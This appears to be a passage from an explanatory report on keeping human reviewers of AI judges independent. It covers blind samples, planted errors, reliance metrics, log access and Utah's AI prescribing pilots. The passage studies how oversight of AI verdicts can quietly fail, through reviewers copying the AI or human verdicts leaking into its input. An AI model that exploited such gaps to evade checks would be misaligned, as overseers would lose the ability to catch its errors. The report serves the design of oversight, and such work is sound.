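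Deleting the AI's verdict would also destroy the evidence that it had misled someone. It is better to keep the verdict in a restricted log, with the AI's error rates, and disclose it to anyone with a legal right to see it. The company should assess reviewers on their false alarms as well as their missed errors, and not on how often they agree with the AI. Sending disagreements to a tie-breaker also helps, because a reviewer who objects to the AI's verdict no longer has to defend the decision alone.

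The third danger is that the reviewer takes the blame for a system that other people designed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. A reviewer who has 30 seconds per case and can't change the AI's settings has little control over the outcome, even though the final verdict is in the reviewer's name.

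The law may reinforce this. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which looked at the UK and Ireland, found that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for AI in healthcare. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

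The log should therefore cover the company's decisions as well as the reviewer's. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises companies to name the reviewer and document their authority, when they should intervene and where they can escalate a problem. The company should also record how many cases the reviewer had to finish that day, how the AI was performing, and which manager approved these conditions. If the reviewer then misses an error, an investigator can ask whether anyone could have caught it in the time available.

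### What the log should hold and who may read it

| Entry | What it helps to establish | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's verdict, model version, full input and time | Whether the AI erred, and whether it judged blind | Auditors, and the reviewer after committing to a verdict |
| The reviewer's first verdict, confidence, reason, sources and time | Whether a person judged the case, and what they concluded alone | The reviewer and auditors, and a tie-breaker after deciding |
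| What the reviewer saw next, the final verdict and the reason for keeping or changing the first | What the AI changed | The reviewer, auditors and staff who handle complaints |
| The AI's error rates and settings, the reviewer's workload, and who approved them | Whether the reviewer had a fair chance of catching the error | The reviewer, auditors and regulators |

The software has to enforce these limits, because a log that anyone can open too early would undo the blinding.

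The company also has to decide how long to keep the entries. The AI Act's six-month minimum may be too short for a malpractice case, which can take years to reach court. The minimum applies only to logs the AI system generates automatically, so it may not cover a first verdict the reviewer types into separate software. A hospital could keep the full record for as long as a patient can bring a claim, then remove the names and keep the verdicts for research.

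## Checking that the judgments are still independent

Judgments that start out independent can stop being independent without anyone noticing. Reviewers might learn how the AI judge tends to rate answers, a software update might show them its verdict before they give their own, or they might start clicking through cases without much thought when the queue gets longer. A company that tracks only how often the reviewers and the AI agree won't detect this, because agreement rises both when the judges improve and when one copies the other.

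### When human labels test the AI

Copying does particular damage when the company uses human verdicts as labels to test or train an AI judge. Take an AI judge that is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases, and labellers who are right on 90 per cent when they judge blind. If their errors are independent, they agree on

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of cases.

The company then shows the AI's verdicts to the labellers, who then adopt the AI's answer in 30 per cent of the disagreements. Agreement rises by 7.8 percentage points to about 82 per cent, although the AI hasn't changed. If the labellers switch at random, their own accuracy falls from 90 to 87 per cent, because they had been right in 18 of every 26 disagreements.

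The inflated figure happens to be closer to the AI's true accuracy than the blind one, but only by luck. If the labellers gave way in 60 per cent of disagreements, it would be 90 per cent. The blind figure is too low because the labellers' mistakes count against the AI, and the company can correct for that. If *h* is the labellers' accuracy and the errors are independent,

AI accuracy = (agreement − (1 − *h*)) / (2*h* − 1) = (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 80 per cent.

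Influenced labels can also lead the company to choose the wrong model. Here a new AI judge, right on 85 per cent of cases and with errors independent of everyone else's, competes with the old one:

| AI judge | True accuracy | Agreement with blind labels | Agreement with labels the old judge influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| New | 85% | 78% | 76% |

### Annotators who see a model's suggestions

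*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this inflation in an experiment with 410 online annotators. The main task was to label 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, using 20 labels such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions.

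Unaided annotators chose 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 suggested. Annotators who saw the suggestions chose 81 to 87 per cent, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The researchers scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text.

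Agreement among the annotators did not reveal the influence of the suggestions. All five agreed on a suggested label 8 per cent of the time when they worked unaided and 38 per cent of the time when the screen had already highlighted it. Annotators with suggestions also felt more confident. A manager who judged the labels by agreement would have preferred the influenced set. The task required interpretation, though, so some of the adopted labels may have been improvements.

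Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, studied a task closer to the bridge company's, deciding whether a source supports a sentence in an AI-written answer. Human assessors gave the same label as GPT-4o in 56 per cent of cases when they worked from scratch and in 72 per cent when they saw its label first. The two groups of cases covered different topics, so seeing the label may not explain the whole difference.

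Another person then judged 537 of the disagreements from scratch. They agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessors only about a third of the time, partly because the assessors had overlooked relevant text. Blind human labels can be wrong too, and some of the AI labels that people copy may correct human mistakes. The company needs a fresh blind judgment of disputed cases before it decides who was mistaken.

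In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), 18 people marked segments in videos, and AI suggestions cut most participants' time by a median of 35 per cent. Their annotations also became more alike, which the researchers attribute to clearer boundaries between segments. A company might accept this similarity in training data, but it shouldn't use the same labels to test the model that made the suggestions. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project that showed annotators the model's output only after they had made their first judgments, and the model still found examples they had overlooked.

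### A random share of blind cases

The company can measure how much the AI's verdicts influence reviewers by hiding the verdicts on a random share of cases and comparing how often reviewers agree with the AI when its verdict is hidden and when it is shown. Software should choose the cases, because reviewers might pick the easy ones. If reviewers agree with the AI on 74 per cent of cases with hidden verdicts and 82 per cent of the others, the 8-point difference comes from seeing the verdicts or from chance. To learn whether seeing the verdicts does harm, the company has to compare the share of AI errors that reviewers catch in each group.

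That comparison needs many cases, because only the AI's errors count. If the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, 1,000 blind cases contain about 50 errors. With a catch rate of 80 per cent, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 11 percentage points,

so the true rate could be anywhere from about 69 to 91 per cent. Halving the margin takes 4,000 cases. With 50 errors in each group, the margin on the difference between blind and exposed reviewers is about 17 points, so the company would notice only a large fall.

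The company also has to know which AI verdicts were wrong. Checking only the disagreements takes less work but is misleading. If reviewers catch 40 of the 50 errors, the other 10 are among the cases where both judges agreed. A company that never examines those cases will find only the 40 errors that were caught and conclude that its reviewers catch every error.

AI researchers already use small blind samples to check AI judges. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) describes a check of 450 answers, half of which the AI judge had passed. The human annotators saw the question, the right answer and the model's response, but not the judge's verdict. They disagreed with the judge on 31 answers. The judge had passed 22 that they rejected and failed 9 that they accepted, so it was probably too lenient. This can't be seen from the overall agreement rate of 93 per cent.

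In *MIRROR* (2026), one of the researchers labelled 420 items with the automated scores hidden, then reviewed the 42 disagreements between the labels and the scores. The researcher attributed 40 to software that had misread a response, one to an ambiguous item and one to a labelling error. The number of disagreements is stronger evidence than the breakdown of their causes, because the researcher explained them after seeing both answers and had helped build the test.

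### Switching after the reveal

In a human-first order, the company can count how often reviewers change their verdicts after seeing the AI's. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measures that split these changes by who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* defines the four outcomes behind them:

| Outcome | First verdict | AI's verdict | What the reviewer does |
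|---|---|---|---|
| Correct self-reliance | Right | Wrong | Keeps the first verdict |
| Over-reliance | Right | Wrong | Switches |
| Correct AI reliance | Wrong | Right | Switches |
| Incorrect self-reliance | Wrong | Right | Keeps the first verdict |

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in the first two rows where the reviewer keeps the correct verdict. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in the last two rows where the reviewer switches to the correct one. A perfect reviewer would score 100 per cent on both.

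All four outcomes begin with a disagreement between the reviewer and the AI. If the reviewer's first verdict, the AI's verdict and the reviewer's final verdict are all "sound", someone who always defers to the AI would leave the same record as someone who always ignores it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 10 used an older approach, based only on the AI's verdict and the final one. That approach counts a shared mistake as over-reliance even if the person had made it before seeing the AI's verdict.

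Raees and Papangelis also point out that neither the rate of agreement nor the rate of switching reveals whether people rely on the AI appropriately. Two reviewers can have identical rates and differ greatly in quality. Both reviewers in this example judge 1,000 cases, are right on 90 per cent of them when blind, and work with the AI that is right on 80 per cent:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
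| Switches when only the AI was right (80 cases) | 60 | 24 |
| Switches when only the reviewer was right (180 cases) | 18 | 54 |
| Switching rate over all disagreements | 30% | 30% |
| Final agreement with the AI | 82% | 82% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 30% |
| Relative self-reliance | 90% | 70% |
| Final accuracy | 94% | 87% |

Reviewer B's two scores add up to 100 per cent, which is what switching at random produces. Reviewer A's add up to 165. The advised people in the tie-breaker study scored 34 and 80 per cent, a total of only 114. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a higher standard by comparing people's results with the best possible combination of their own predictions and the AI's. This comparison also requires people to make a prediction before the reveal.

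An average over all cases can hide a failure to catch errors. Mishra and colleagues tested explanations that raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the display, but didn't help people override wrong advice.

First verdicts can also become less independent over time. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with help from AI models, one of which had been trained on too many cases of dengue fever. The researchers noticed that repeated use of the AI could influence even the estimates people made before seeing its advice. The company can check for this by giving some blind cases to reviewers who have never worked with the AI.

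### Planted errors

Blind samples contain few AI errors, so the company can plant more. It attaches a verdict of "sound" to answers it knows are wrong and mixes them into the queue, showing the verdict to some reviewers and hiding it from others. With 200 planted errors, the margin of error on an 80 per cent catch rate is under 6 percentage points. Finding 200 natural errors would take about 4,000 cases. The software has to remove the planted answers before publication.

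The catch rate depends heavily on what kind of errors the company plants. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but just 31 per cent of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions.

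A company that planted only swapped digits might report a catch rate of 82 per cent. If four-fifths of its AI's real errors were of the hardest kind, which people catch 31 per cent of the time, and the rest were swapped digits, the true rate would be about 41 per cent (0.2 × 82 + 0.8 × 31). Past AI errors make better test cases than invented ones, although they leave out any kind of error that nobody has caught. The company should also plant correct answers that look wrong, to measure false alarms. On one table where the AI's figure was correct but seemed doubtful, only 21 per cent of people accepted it.

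Beck and colleagues also found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure, and that a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Rejecting an answer should therefore take reviewers no more effort than approving one, and they should be able to add the correction later. The company should tell reviewers that it plants errors but keep them rare, because people who expect many errors become unusually ready to object.

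### Time before committing

Timing reviewers' first verdicts can reveal which ones are placeholders. Nobody can check a bridge's opening date in two seconds, so a run of two-second verdicts should count as missing data rather than as blind judgments.

A longer review time proves much less. In the emissions experiment, people spent an average of 54 seconds on items where the AI was wrong and 55 where it was right, and the average was the same whether or not they answered correctly. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators took 54 seconds per quote unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, yet they adopted most of the suggestions. Some of the added time may have gone to answering an extra question about the suggestions. Reviewers also get faster with practice, so the company should compare their times with those of experienced colleagues on similar cases.

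### Running the AI again

The company can test its AI judge's independence by running it again on a sample of past cases, with nothing from the reviewer in its context. If the AI's original verdicts match the reviewers' on 82 per cent of cases but its new verdicts match on only 74 per cent, human verdicts are probably leaking into the AI's input. A difference of that size on a few hundred cases would justify searching the saved inputs for earlier scores, notes and drafts.

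A second test measures how much a leaked human verdict would affect the AI judge. The company runs the same cases without a human verdict, with a correct one and with a wrong one, and counts how often the AI's verdict changes. It also needs to repeat the run without a human verdict, because AI verdicts vary a little between identical runs. The test is still necessary when the AI judge can look up the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false earlier verdict can change an AI judge's answer even then, much as in the earlier prompt experiments.

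### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. Physician review loosens in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

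A similar Utah pilot, in which the company Legion's AI renews psychiatric medication, uses the rate of agreement between physicians and the AI to decide when to loosen review. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98 per cent agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians review before the prescription goes out. It then requires more than 99 per cent agreement on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. After that, review moves to monthly random samples.

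Under this kind of rule, the AI can pass because physicians follow its decisions. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10 of the first 250 requests, and physicians never object to a correct decision. If a physician judges each request without seeing the AI's decision and catches 8 of the errors, the two agree on 96.8 per cent of requests and the AI fails. If the physician sees the AI's decision first and catches only 4, they agree on 98.4 per cent and the AI passes. The stricter second stage might still stop it, but by then patients are receiving prescriptions before anyone reviews them.

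Nolla's three stages each have room for a blind sample:

| Stage | Where the blind sample could go |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | For a random half, the physician chooses a treatment before seeing the AI's, then approves or changes the prescription |
| Patients 101 to 500 | The physician reviews the patient's information with the AI's decision hidden, which delays nobody because the prescription has already gone out |
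| Weekly sample | The physician judges every sampled case blind, along with a few planted errors |

A physician who hasn't seen the AI's choice may pick a different but equally suitable cream, so a second physician should decide whether each disagreement reflects an error. The samples are also small. If physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, the AI's true error rate could still be about 3 per cent, even if they would have noticed every mistake. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the next 400 patients would contain only about 20 errors, too few to measure a catch rate more precisely than plus or minus 17 percentage points. Planted cases would help most with this problem. Utah has also brought in third-party evaluators, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*, and they could prepare those cases without telling the physicians.

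The blind sample shouldn't shrink as the other reviews do, because once physicians stop checking every prescription, the sample becomes the main way to discover that the AI has got worse.

### Signs of failure and how to respond

The company should decide in advance how large a change will prompt action, using the margins of error above, so that it doesn't react to chance variation or explain away a real decline.

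| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer AI errors on exposed cases than on blind ones | They are following the AI's verdicts | Hide the verdict until they commit, and keep the first verdict as a flag |
| Reviewers miss planted errors even when blind | They lack time, knowledge or good sources | Reduce the workload, train them or improve their sources |
| Relative self-reliance falls | They give up correct objections after the reveal | Send disagreements to a tie-breaker |
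| Relative AI reliance is close to zero | They ignore the AI's correct verdicts | Send disagreements to a tie-breaker, or stop paying for a reveal that changes nothing |
| The two reliance scores add up to about 100% | They can't tell good advice from bad | Don't let them settle disagreements alone |
| Agreement rises on blind cases too | The AI or the reviewers have improved, reviewers have absorbed its habits, or a verdict is leaking | Test reviewers who have never used the AI, and inspect what each judge saw |
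| First verdicts arrive too fast or are nearly all the same | Reviewers are entering placeholders | Exclude those verdicts from the blind statistics and check the workload |
| Saved AI verdicts match the reviewers' more often than fresh runs do | Human verdicts are reaching the AI | Remove them from the input and run the affected cases again |
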